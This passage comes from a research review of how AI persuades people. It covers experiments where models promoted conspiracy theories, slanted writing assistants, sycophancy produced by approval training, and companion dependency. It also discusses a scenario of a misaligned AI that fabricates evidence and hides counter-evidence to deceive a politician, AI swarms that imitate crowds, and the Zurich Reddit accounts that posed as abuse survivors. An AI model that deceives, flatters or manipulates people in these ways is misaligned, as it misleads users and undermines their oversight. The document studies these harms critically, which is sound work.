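| Costello, Pelrine and colleagues | GPT-4o without safeguards | 12.1 | 13.6 | 53% |
| | Ordinary GPT-4o | 12.9 | 11.9 | 48% |
| | GPT-4o told to be accurate | 11.0 | 4.6 | 29% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.1 | 23.2 | 58% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3 | 16.1 | 39% |
| | Grok 4 | 18.5 | 20.9 | 53% |

The gaps between T and F for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and for the first two versions of GPT-4o could be due to chance. For most of these AI persuaders, roughly half of the persuasion would have to favour the truth to keep true beliefs from losing ground. The clearest exception is GPT-4o when instructed to use only accurate arguments. The instruction cut its success at promoting conspiracies by about two thirds and barely affected its success at debunking them. It didn't try to promote the conspiracy in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and it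 often ended up arguing against the conspiracy as it brought in accurate facts.

GPT-5.2 behaved like this without being told to. When the researchers asked it to promote a conspiracy theory, it usually argued against the theory, and belief in it fell by 14 points. So the strongest truth advantage in these experiments came much more from restrictions on the AI than from listeners' judgement.

Truth had some advantages that the averages don't show. With GPT-4o without its safeguards, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when it argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. In their last experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues also asked people to write a social media post about the theory and say how likely they would be to share it. After the AI argued against a theory, the share of people who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. When the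 AI argued for one, that share rose by less than 9 points with each of the four models. The posts were only an exercise, but people may be more careful about what they repeat in public than about what they come to believe privately, which would slow the spread of false beliefs.

### Accurate and inaccurate claims

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that the changes that made AI models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate. It measured accuracy as the share of a model's fact-checkable claims that scored above 50 out of 100 in an automated check. The models still persuaded people, although false claims should make a persuader less effective if listeners can spot them.

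In the contests between AI and expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how far people moved than the number of accurate claims. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Their sense that a persuader had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of that persuader's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Mistakes by the automated fact-checker would weaken the measured correlation, but they are unlikely to have hidden a strong one.

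Participants in the conspiracy experiments even preferred the AI when it misled them. They rated the unrestricted GPT-4o's arguments as stronger, and said it gave them more new information, when it promoted a theory than when it argued against one. This may be partly because an AI that lies can always invent surprising evidence. Participants had also picked theories they found half credible, so the AI was contradicting them when it argued against the theory.

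An AI can also mislead people with true statements, which psychologists call paltering. It might mention a real government secret from the 1960s, leave out what happened next, and let the listener draw the wrong conclusion. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that when ordinary GPT-4o promoted a conspiracy, belief rose by 11.5 points even in the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate. When the model was told to be accurate, belief rose by 5.1 points in the equivalent quarter. Checking each claim separately would miss much of this, because the AI misleads through which facts it includes and leaves out.

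### Noticing bad intent and judging the source

Jones and colleagues tested whether people can judge an AI's competence and its intentions, as epistemic vigilance requires. They instructed one of their AI advisers to be wrong every time. Participants who learned the correct answer after each question noticed that this adviser was unreliable, and rated the frequency of its errors at 5.6 on a scale of 1 to 7. But they couldn't tell whether the errors were deliberate. When asked why the adviser was wrong, they gave almost the same rating to honest mistakes (5.7) as to instructions to mislead them (5.9).

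Noticing errors helped only somewhat. After the adviser had been wrong four times in a row, 61% of people still accepted its answer, right or wrong, to a fifth question they were unsure about. In a later experiment, participants had already answered the final question correctly and confidently, so the adviser was always arguing for a falsehood. When people had seen the correct answers to earlier questions, the adviser succeeded 67% of the time if its earlier advice had been good and 21% if it had been bad. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. A track record protects people only if they find out whether earlier advice was right. People usually find out whether directions to a restaurant were right, but they may never learn whether a claim about a trade policy was true.

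A general distrust of AI reduces its influence. Across the four conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI less changed their beliefs less, and so did frequent users of AI. But distrust made people harder to persuade in both directions, so it would make them less likely to accept good information as well as bad.

### Labels and warnings

Labelling a message as AI-generated doesn't seem to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans policy messages written by AI. They told some people that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far people changed their minds. AI also outdid human persuaders in two conversation experiments,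 even though most people who talked to it realised that it was an AI (91% with Claude in the quiz experiment and 94% with GPT-5 in the experiment by Jones and colleagues).

European law nevertheless relies on disclosure. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious, and requires labels on deepfakes and some AI-written text about matters of public interest. The Act set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026, and amendments that entered into force that July postponed the separate duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Knowing that a speaker is an AI is less useful than knowing who pays for it and what it is trying to achieve.

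Forewarning goes further by telling people to expect persuasion or error. Participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues were told that their adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically. People in the quiz experiment were told that the help they got "may or may not be helpful", and the voters who talked to chatbots about election candidates knew that the AI would try to persuade them. All of these groups still changed their minds. But everyone in each experiment received the same notice, so the results can't show how much further people would have moved without it. Carrella and colleagues varied whether people were warned, and found that well-matched advertisements kept their advantage even with a warning.

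Inoculation, or prebunking, gives people facts and arguments against a false claim before they encounter it. The follow-ups to the Trump and Kirk conversations suggest that an AI can deliver it. After a second attempt on Trump's life two months later, people who had talked to the debunking AI had about half the odds of believing that the truth would stay hidden from most people. The Kirk conversations had no detectable effect on suspicions about a mass shooting at a church a few weeks afterwards. Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower a month later, but the difference fell to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant once Costello, Rabb and colleagues adjusted for who had returned to answer the survey.

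Inoculating people against a persuasive AI is probably harder than inoculating them against human persuaders. Many inoculation programmes teach people to recognise tactics such as emotional language and false choices. An AI that supplies dozens of plausible claims in a calm tone uses few of these tactics, and nobody can prepare people for every false claim it might make.

### Asking for the other side

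Hearing an opposing argument has the best results of any of the ordinary defences. Carro and colleagues' participants improved when they read two AIs arguing against each other, but not when they read only one. The conspiracy experiments tested something similar. After an AI had talked people into a theory, the researchers told them that it had misled them, and a second AI rebutted its false claims. Among people who had talked to a model with its safeguards removed, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. One person was 49% sure that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, 99% sure after talking to ordinary GPT-4o, and 10% sure after the correction.

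These corrections were made under very favourable conditions. They came straight after the deception, addressed the first AI's specific claims, and followed an announcement that it had been dishonest. Outside an experiment, people have to decide for themselves when to look for the other side. If they rely on how suspicious they feel, they will often choose the wrong occasions, because their suspicion is barely related to inaccuracy. Always asking for the best opposing case before an important decision would avoid this problem, but it takes time, and most people won't do it for every opinion.

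### An AI that checks other AIs

A personal AI could do some of that work by reading what other AIs tell its user and pointing out errors or missing context. It could check claims as fast as another AI makes them, which no person can do. The corrections in the conspiracy experiments are encouraging. In the experiment with ordinary GPT-4o, the same model both misled people and corrected them, so a checker may not need to be more capable than the persuader.

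But even a good checker will make mistakes, and they add up over a long conversation. Suppose an AI makes 37 checkable claims, about the average in the contests with expert persuaders, and 10% of them are false. A checker that catches 90% of the false claims but also wrongly flags 5% of the true ones will raise about five flags, of which

(37 × 0.9 × 0.05)/(37 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 37 × 0.9 × 0.05) = 1/3

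are mistaken. If the persuader switches to paltering and says only true things, every flag on a claim is mistaken, and a user who sees enough of these may stop paying attention. To deal with paltering, the checker has to say what the persuader left out, which means making a case of its own.

A fact-checking AI can also be confidently wrong, particularly about recent events. In 34 of the conversations about the Kirk assassination, the AI, which researchers had instructed to correct false beliefs, told participants that Charlie Kirk had not been murdered.

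The main difficulty is that the user must trust the checker. Someone who can't spot a persuader's false claims can't easily spot a checker's false corrections either, and whoever controls the checker gains the influence that the persuader loses. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly argue that if audiences can't screen out inaccurate claims from persuasive AI, accuracy will depend mostly on the people who build and deploy the systems. Using several checkers from different companies might help, since diverse groups of AI judges did better at keeping a correct minority view than groups of near-identical ones. Users could also test a checker on questions whose answers they will soon learn, because people in the experiments learned which adviser to rely on from quick feedback. That would catch a careless checker, but one that is right about train times and tomorrow's weather could still mislead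 its users about an election.

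## What happens when the influence comes from a trusted assistant?

Many people already rely on an AI assistant for answers they can't easily check. They start the conversation, want help and have probably had good answers from it before, whereas an advertisement interrupts people and a canvasser plainly wants their vote. If the assistant's answers favor one side, possibly nobody intended this, so asking who is behind the message and what they want may not help. The closest human parallels are a family doctor or a news channel that someone has watched for years, and partisan channels had much larger effects than campaign leaflets.

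### Writing with an assistant

Some of the earliest evidence comes from autocomplete. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggestions from GPT-3 whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to favour one side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. An assistant that criticised social media had a similar effect in the other direction.

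Laziness explains only part of this. People wrote 63% of their sentences without help, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the post leaned towards the assistant's view. The posts leaned that way from the first sentence, whereas they should have drifted towards it gradually if the assistant's arguments had convinced people as they wrote. Jakesch and colleagues call the effect "latent persuasion", because the model makes some opinions easier to express than others, whether or not anyone intends it to.

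Several of the same researchers ran two follow-up experiments with 2,582 people in total. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) found in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* that biased suggestions shown to people as they wrote influenced them more than the same arguments presented as a list. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that the suggestions shifted opinion by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, or about 12 points out of 100. People who accepted none of the suggested words shifted too. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* adds that about three quarters of users called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

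It isn't clear why writing makes people easier to influence. They may infer their opinions from what they have just written. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests that when people rework a suggestion to fit their own tone and experience, they also adopt its framing, though the study can't establish cause. All of these experiments used deliberately one-sided assistants and measured opinion soon afterwards, so they show what a biased assistant could do in the short term.

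Ordinary assistants have slants too, but smaller ones. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) told nine models from five families to improve or draft social media posts while preserving the original meaning. The models still shifted the opinions in the posts, mostly in similar directions. In one collection, one of Google's Gemma models made posts more favourable to their subject on every topic except atheism. The topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so the slant wasn't simply partisan.

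Tsirtsis and colleagues then modelled what happens when people read each other's edited posts. In their model, each person's opinion is a weighted average of their original view and the posts they see, and the AI pulls every post part of the way towards a fixed point. If everybody starts with the same opinion, the final shift in opinion, divided by the shift from a single edit, is

(1 − λ)/(1 − (1 − λ) × m)

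where λ is the weight people give their original view and m is the share of an opinion that survives editing. Suppose everyone starts at 50 out of 100 and the AI moves each post a tenth of the way towards 80. A single edit turns 50 into 53. If people give their original view a weight of 20%, opinion settles at about 59, nearly three times as large a shift. If they give it 50%, opinion settles just below 53. A small slant therefore grows only among people who follow each other closely.

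### Slanted answers and summaries

Most people use an assistant to look things up. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 299 American Democrats and Republicans a version of GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. Participants asked it about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. About four fifths began by asking what the subject was, and only about 6% wanted the model's opinion. Participants also used the model to help them divide a city budget.

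The biased models moved people even against their party's usual position. Democrats who used the conservative model took 5.7 percentage points of the budget away from education, while Republicans who used the liberal one gave education 5.0 points more. People who noticed the bias were no less affected by it. On subjects that liberals tend to support, even the neutral model made people in both parties more liberal, and the liberal model did not move them any further.

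Search engines now put AI summaries above their results, so people can encounter a slant without choosing to consult an AI. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages on four debated health issues. A summary that stressed benefits or harms moved attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation compared with a page without one (5 points on a 0–100 scale if the standard deviation were 20). Only the summaries that stressed harms clearly changed what people intended to do or which policies they supported. The study doesn't show whether a summary written by a person would have worked just as well, because the comparison page had no summary.

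A slant can also be hard to find. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model's average leaning can differ from its leaning on a particular topic, so a single score for each model could mislead. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models answered positively when asked directly about atheism, but tended to slant posts against it when editing them. They also audited the feature of the social network X in which xAI's model Grok explains posts, and found that Grok supplied context that agreed with posts on abortion more often when the posts were pro-life. They traced this to one guideline from X, so whoever runs an assistant can evidently change its slant with very little text.

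Warnings seem to reduce an AI's influence more when it converses with people than when it helps them write. Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some writers about their assistant's bias before or after they used it, but neither reduced its influence. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) tested warnings on people whose misconceptions a chatbot was correcting. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a 0–4 scale without a warning, and by 0.86 with the stronger of two warnings about political bias. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that even a general warning before the conversation offers some protection.

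The difference may arise because people in a conversation can attribute a claim to the chatbot and discount it, while a writer who has adapted a suggestion thinks of it as their own. However, the chatbot was right about the misconceptions, so the people who had been warned discounted accurate corrections and kept more of their errors.

### How training for approval produces flattery

A slanted assistant pushes its users towards one position, while a sycophantic one tends to flatter users or agree with whatever they already believe, even when this makes its answers less accurate. Sycophancy can arise from ordinary post-training, in which developers reward a model for replies that people rate highly.

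Suppose people comparing two equally good replies prefer the more agreeable one 55% of the time. In the standard mathematical model of this training, the odds that the model gives the agreeable reply are multiplied by

(0.55/0.45)^(1/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. If β is 0.05, the multiplier is about 55. A model that agreed half the time before training would then agree about 98% of the time, although the people rating it had only a slight preference for agreement.

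In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it, because it had made the model conspicuously flattering. OpenAI said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the reward that limited sycophancy. The update had done well in a trial with a small number of users, perhaps because they enjoyed the flattery.

The problem extends beyond one update. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. Because every poster in this set had been judged wrong, any mistake by a model favoured the poster, so the 51% figure probably exaggerates how one-sided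 the models are in general.

Cheng and colleagues also had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. After talking to a sycophantic version, people rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale than people who talked to a version that didn't simply endorse their actions. They were also half a point less willing to repair the relationship. This may be partly because the sycophantic version mentioned the other person less. Some of the gap may also come from the other version making people doubt themselves.

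People trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, thought its replies were better and were more willing to use it again. A developer who follows user ratings therefore has little reason to remove the flattery. In the simulations by Williams, Carroll and colleagues described earlier, a model rewarded for high user ratings learned which users would welcome harmful encouragement.

One of the oldest findings about campaigns is that they mostly make people surer of what they already think. A sycophantic assistant can do the same, both in politics and on private matters that no campaign would address, such as a quarrel with a sister. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models on contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia, and found that their answers moved towards the user's stated ideology. If such answers made liberals more liberal and conservatives more conservative by the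 same amount, average opinion would not change.

### Companions and repeated use

Most experiments on persuasion last minutes, while people may talk to the same assistant for years. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial in which 2,028 British adults each talked to a Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers adjusted the model's activations to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The more relationship-seeking versions joked, simulated emotion and claimed to have had experiences.

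People found the warmer versions more engaging, but the gap shrank from 11 points out of 100 in the first session to 4 by the twentieth. Meanwhile, people's sadness at the end of conversations increased, and it increased faster with the warmer versions. By the end of the trial, 23% of participants wanted the AI more while liking it less, a pattern that Kirk and colleagues associate with dependency. About one extra person showed this pattern for every 23 who had a warm version rather than a cold one. A month of daily conversations with the warm versions did not measurably improve mental health or loneliness.

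People in the trial who talked to warmer versions for a month were also about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI really is conscious. In a separate group who had only one conversation, the difference was less than 1 point and could have been due to chance. The effect may grow with use, but the single-conversation group answered a month after their conversation, so any effect may have faded by then.

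Giving the model access to a user's earlier conversations made little difference to how engaging people found it. Warm versions seemed personalised even to people whose chat history the model couldn't see. This fits the earlier finding that an AI can benefit from appearing to understand its listener. Engagement and attachment are different from persuasion, though, so the result doesn't settle whether a long history would help an AI argue for something. Barnes suggested that a companion could sway its user about as much as an opinionated partner does. The trial's results make the attachment part of her scenario more plausible than it was in 2021.

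### Delusions in long conversations

Since 2025, journalists have described people who became convinced, during long chatbot conversations, that they had made a great discovery or awakened a conscious machine. They often call this "AI psychosis", though it isn't a recognised diagnosis. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined about 391,000 messages from the chat logs of 19 such users. Nine users had pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine discussed whether the AI was sentient. Four felt they had supernatural powers. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the average was about 82, so a few must have been extremely long.

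In one plausible mechanism, a user proposes an unusual idea, the chatbot praises and elaborates on it, and the user comes back with a stronger version. The growing transcript then makes further agreement more likely, because a language model fits its replies to the text so far. Jakesch and colleagues encountered this tendency by accident. When participants argued strongly against the assigned position, GPT-3's suggestions began to follow the participants' views instead, and the researchers had to insert extra instructions throughout the text to stop it.

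*DelusionEval* (2026) turned transcripts from 18 users who had reported harm into 677 test conversations and found that current chatbots still behave in ways associated with delusional spirals. It can't show how often such conversations happen, because it drew only on users who had already reported harm.

Evidence on frequency is much weaker. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI then claimed 800 million weekly users, so that would be about 560,000 people. But schizophrenia alone affects roughly 0.3% of the world's population, so many of these people would probably have been ill without ChatGPT. The estimate also relies on what people typed, which is a poor substitute for a diagnosis.

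Psychiatrists have also reported cases. Keith Sakata of the University of California, San Francisco, said in 2025 that he had seen 12 patients that year who were hospitalized after losing touch with reality in connection with AI. He didn't think AI was the only cause, and pointed to other factors such as lost sleep and drug use. Heavy chatbot use could bring on a delusion, worsen one that had already begun, or be an early sign of illness, since people who are becoming manic often sleep little and write a lot. Researchers can't distinguish these possibilities using chat logs from people who were harmed. They would need to follow a large group from before they became heavy users, or compare how often people fall ill before and after a chatbot becomes less sycophantic.

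When a user supplies part of a belief and an assistant supplies the rest, the result doesn't fit the usual model of propaganda well, because nobody chose the belief or the person who would hold it. Fact-checkers can't prepare a rebuttal to a theory of physics that only one person has heard of. The effect would also be hard to detect in experiments, because they measure movement towards a position chosen beforehand, and each user may end up with a different belief.

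### Paid recommendations

When someone pays to influence what an assistant says, there can again be an identifiable persuader. Burtell and Woodside imagined a user asking a virtual partner what to have for dinner and getting the name of a restaurant that had paid for the mention. The same partner might ask what the user thought of a political debate, then steer the conversation towards doubts about one of the candidates.

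Chatbot advertising has begun more cautiously. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for adults in the United States on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. It promised to label the advertisements, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence the answers. Anthropic said soon afterwards that its assistant Claude would remain free of advertising. A labelled advertisement below an answer is ordinary advertising, and the record of human persuasion suggests that its average effect will be small. If advertisers could pay to change the answer itself, the situation would be much closer to the experiments with slanted assistants, in which most people did not notice the slant.

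The evidence on purchases is more limited than that on opinions. In the experiment on moral values described earlier, people were willing to pay more for a service when the chatbot's arguments fitted their values. Xu and colleagues cite research in which a sponsored result at the top of a search page influenced what consumers chose. The summaries in their own study also changed attitudes more at the top of the page than in the middle, but position made no such difference to intentions. If position by itself can influence choices, an assistant that recommends a single product should have considerably more influence than a page of ten links.

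A paid slant could also be too small for any one customer to notice. Suppose an assistant should recommend two equally good hotels equally often, but a payment raises one hotel's share to 60%. Someone who asks once or twice can't detect this, but an auditor who asked about 200 times would have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the share were 51%, the auditor would need nearly 20,000 questions for the same chance. The auditor would also have to imitate real users closely, because an assistant could make paid recommendations only to people who seem ready to buy.

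### An adviser with its own aims

The assistants discussed so far have had only the aims their developers or advertisers gave them. Rushing (2026), in *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, considers a much more capable AI that deliberately tries to convince people of something false. The danger he describes is an adviser that has been right so often that ignoring it would be unreasonable. He thinks the usual picture of a persuasive AI as a brilliant salesman is mistaken.

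Rushing's main example is a politician whose AI claims that a trusted human adviser is secretly undermining them. A think-tank report and emails from constituents support the claim, but the AI wrote or selected most of this material. When the politician asks for evidence on the other side, the AI supplies the weakest it can find. The politician also remembers that ignoring the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill cost the state $40 million. He thinks such an AI could persuade most people of something "slightly crazy", though not that 1 + 1 = 3.

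He answers three objections:

- AI may spread too slowly through government to reach the people who matter. Rushing replies that legislative staff already use it to summarise bills and prepare for debates, and that in January 2026 the Pentagon announced plans to put leading models on all its networks.
- People are stubborn when they have a reason not to believe something. Rushing thinks that their incentives will mostly favour belief, because officials who distrust a very capable adviser will work more slowly and lose to rivals who trust it. The AI can also present its claim as good for the listener's career.
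- Somebody will expose the lie. Rushing answers that corrections often fail even when they reach people, and that an assistant which filters someone's reading can keep them out of sight. A rival AI would need both a motive to expose the lie and a chance to do so.

Suppose the politician initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the adviser is disloyal, and each supporting source is three times as likely to appear if the accusation is true. Six independent sources would raise that chance to 88%. If all six come from the same AI, they should count as one, and the chance should rise only to about 3%. Rushing's scenario therefore depends heavily on the victim not knowing where the sources came from.

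It also depends on the assistants around the politician pushing the same claim. They could easily do so if one AI serves the whole office, and Rushing recommends against giving its copies a large shared memory. His argument is harder to make for separate systems. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different companies lean in similar directions without any collusion, probably because they learned from much of the same text. But a shared leaning on gun control wouldn't lead several systems to invent the same accusation against the same person. That would require communication between the systems, a common saboteur or very similar aims, and Rushing leaves open how likely this is. If none of these is present, a second assistant could check the first, with the limits discussed earlier.

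Rushing also expects most officials to check very little, though he gives no figures. Suppose a politician independently verifies a random 5% of what the AI tells them. A single lie then has a 95% chance of going unchecked. If the AI tells the same lie to 100 politicians who each check at that rate, the chance that at least one of them checks it is over 99%. Deceiving a whole government should therefore be much riskier for the AI than deceiving one person, as long as the check gives a clear answer and whoever finds the lie tells the others.

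Neither condition is certain. An AI could choose lies that are hard to verify, such as claims about somebody's motives. A politician who caught a lie might still take it for an ordinary mistake, since assistants make many. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people noticed that an adviser was unreliable but couldn't tell whether its errors were deliberate. Random checks would protect officials better if the officials kept a shared record of the errors they found, because several mistakes that all favoured one conclusion would look suspicious even if each had an innocent explanation.

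## What changes when AI speaks with many voices and on every side?

Most experiments so far have paired one AI with one person. Across a population, an AI can also pose as many people, argue for both sides of a dispute at once, and write text for other AI systems to read. Studies of single conversations provide little evidence about these uses, because people also form opinions by watching what others seem to think.

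### False crowds

People are influenced by what many others seem to believe or do, an effect called social proof. Following the majority is often sensible. If most members of a gardening forum recommend the same fertiliser, a newcomer can reasonably buy it without hearing their reasons. Someone who controls many accounts can exploit this habit by making a view seem widely held, even without a strong argument for it.

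Suppose 300 of a forum's 1,000 members hold a view, and 200 artificial accounts join them. Apparent support rises from 30% to about 42% (500 of 1,200), although nobody has changed their mind. With 400 artificial accounts, it would reach 50%. Fewer are needed if they post more often than real members, because readers see posts rather than a count of members. If each artificial account posts three times as often as a real member, 200 of them write as many posts as 600 people, and the view appears in 900 of every 1,600 posts, or about 56%.

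False crowds can also spoil a group's judgement. If 1,000 people answer a question independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, about 600 will be right, and the majority answer will almost certainly be correct. If 250 artificial accounts then back the wrong answer, it appears to lead by 650 to 600.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025, since published in *Science*) that AI makes this kind of deception much easier. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Older networks of fake accounts tended to post the same text at the same times, which helped platforms find them, but a swarm could look like many unrelated people. It could also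 promote one view in communities that otherwise have little in common, making the view seem to have support on all sides.

Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional. They attribute the lack of detectable effects from Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign partly to the cost and slow pace of human work. Another problem was that most users hardly saw the campaign's posts, and better software wouldn't necessarily fix that.

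Suspicion of false crowds could also do harm. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that if people expect many accounts to be fake, they may rely on names they already know, such as celebrities, politicians and big brands. Ordinary people would then find it harder to be heard, and their opponents could dismiss them as bots. Vigilance would protect people from false crowds partly by making them ignore crowds in general, including the real ones that grassroots movements depend on.

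The Chinese company GoLaxy may have tried to build something like a swarm. In August 2025 two researchers at Vanderbilt University, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson, described some of its internal documents. By their account, GoLaxy's system follows online debates, compiles profiles of individuals and uses AI to write posts for lifelike accounts. The documents refer to work on Hong Kong and Taiwan, and to profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress. GoLaxy denied running a bot network or doing any work on elections. The documents are good evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to do, but a firm that sells influence has reasons to exaggerate its abilities, and nothing in the documents shows that anyone changed their mind.

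### How large a minority has to be

A committed minority is a group that keeps promoting a view and never gives it up. AI accounts fit the description perfectly, since nobody can convert them. Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, modelled what such a group does to a population in which each person holds opinion A, opinion B or both. The model repeats three steps:

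1. A randomly chosen speaker voices one of their opinions to a randomly chosen listener.
2. If the listener already holds that opinion, both of them drop any other.
3. If not, the listener adds it to the one they hold.

Someone who holds only B therefore can't switch in one step. Hearing A makes them hold both opinions. They then drop B if they hear A again or voice A to someone who holds it, and they drop A if they hear B or voice B to someone who holds it. At the start, the committed minority holds A and everyone else holds B. If the minority is less than about 10% of the population, B survives for a time that grows exponentially with the number of people, so in a large society it lasts practically forever. Above that threshold, everyone converts to A in a time that grows only with the logarithm of the number of people. The change is abrupt, since about 65% of the population still holds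 only B just below the threshold.

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea on 194 people in ten online groups. In each round, group members were paired at random and each typed a name for a pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who insisted on a different one. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up between 25% and 31%, at least 72% were. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate determined whether the new name took over.

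In the forum of 1,000 people, 111 artificial accounts would make up 10% of the total and 333 would make up 25%. The 200 accounts in the example would make up 17%, which meets the 10% threshold but not the 25% one. The review *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) reports published estimates of the threshold from 3.5% to 40%. Centola and colleagues warn that 25% isn't a universal figure, and in their model the threshold rises with the number of past interactions people remember.

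Both studies probably make political beliefs look easier to overturn than they are. People in the model by Xie and colleagues lose nothing by giving up an opinion and can't tell which speakers are committed. The people in the experiment were paid to agree with each other and had no reason to care which name won. The results are a better guide to conventions, such as which words count as polite or which opinions a group will tolerate, than to beliefs, such as whether a tax is fair.

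An operator could target small groups instead of trying to convert a whole country. Eight artificial accounts added to a group of 24 people would make up 25% of the enlarged group. Centola and colleagues noted in 2018 that China's government already paid people to pose as ordinary members of online communities. The cost of staffing thousands of small groups used to limit this method, but AI could remove most of that cost.

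### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Members award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view, which gave the researchers a measure of success. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the accounts posted 1,783 comments, but the archive that moderators later released with Reddit's permission holds 1,532.

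For each post, the system drafted several replies and a language model chose among them. Some replies drew on the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their earlier posts. In a draft paper that it later withdrew, the team claimed that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones. No journal reviewed that result. It also compares selected replies with members' unselected comments, and it comes from a forum where people ask to be challenged.

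*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the released comments. In 43% of them, the AI claimed an identity, such as a profession, an ethnicity or the experience of surviving abuse. Nearly 65% appealed to personal experience, and 75% cited outside sources such as laws or research. Compared with human counterarguments on the forum, the comments were more adversarial and relied more on citations than on experience. Jaidka and Ahmed can't tell which of these features persuaded anyone, or which of the several models behind the accounts wrote each comment.

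The invented identities matter because they hide an AI's lack of personal experience, which is one of its handicaps as a persuader. An account that doesn't disclose it is an AI can claim to have eaten at the restaurant it recommends.

The researchers told the moderators about the study only after it had ended, and the moderators told members on 26 April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) describes the dispute that followed. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but said the subject was important enough to justify doing so, that disclosure would have made the study unworkable, and that they had checked every comment for harm. The moderators objected that the accounts had posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado,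 called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether members could still trust that they were talking to people.

A university ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but considered the risks minimal and thought blocking publication would be disproportionate. Reddit then threatened legal action. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university said the results would not be published and that it was investigating how the study was run.

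The claim that disclosure would have ruined the study is weaker than it sounds. Hackenburg and colleagues later compared AI and human persuaders without telling participants which one they were talking to, but everyone had agreed to take part in research. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, which involved no unwitting participants. Neither method shows how members of a real community react to an AI they take for a fellow member, so the Zurich team did have something to gain from secrecy, though this doesn't settle whether it was worth deceiving people about sexual violence.

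Researchers have continued to run experiments on Reddit users without their consent, though milder ones. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026), automated accounts gave awards to users. Some accounts described themselves as bots and others as human fans. The researchers planned to explain the study in a public post after publication.

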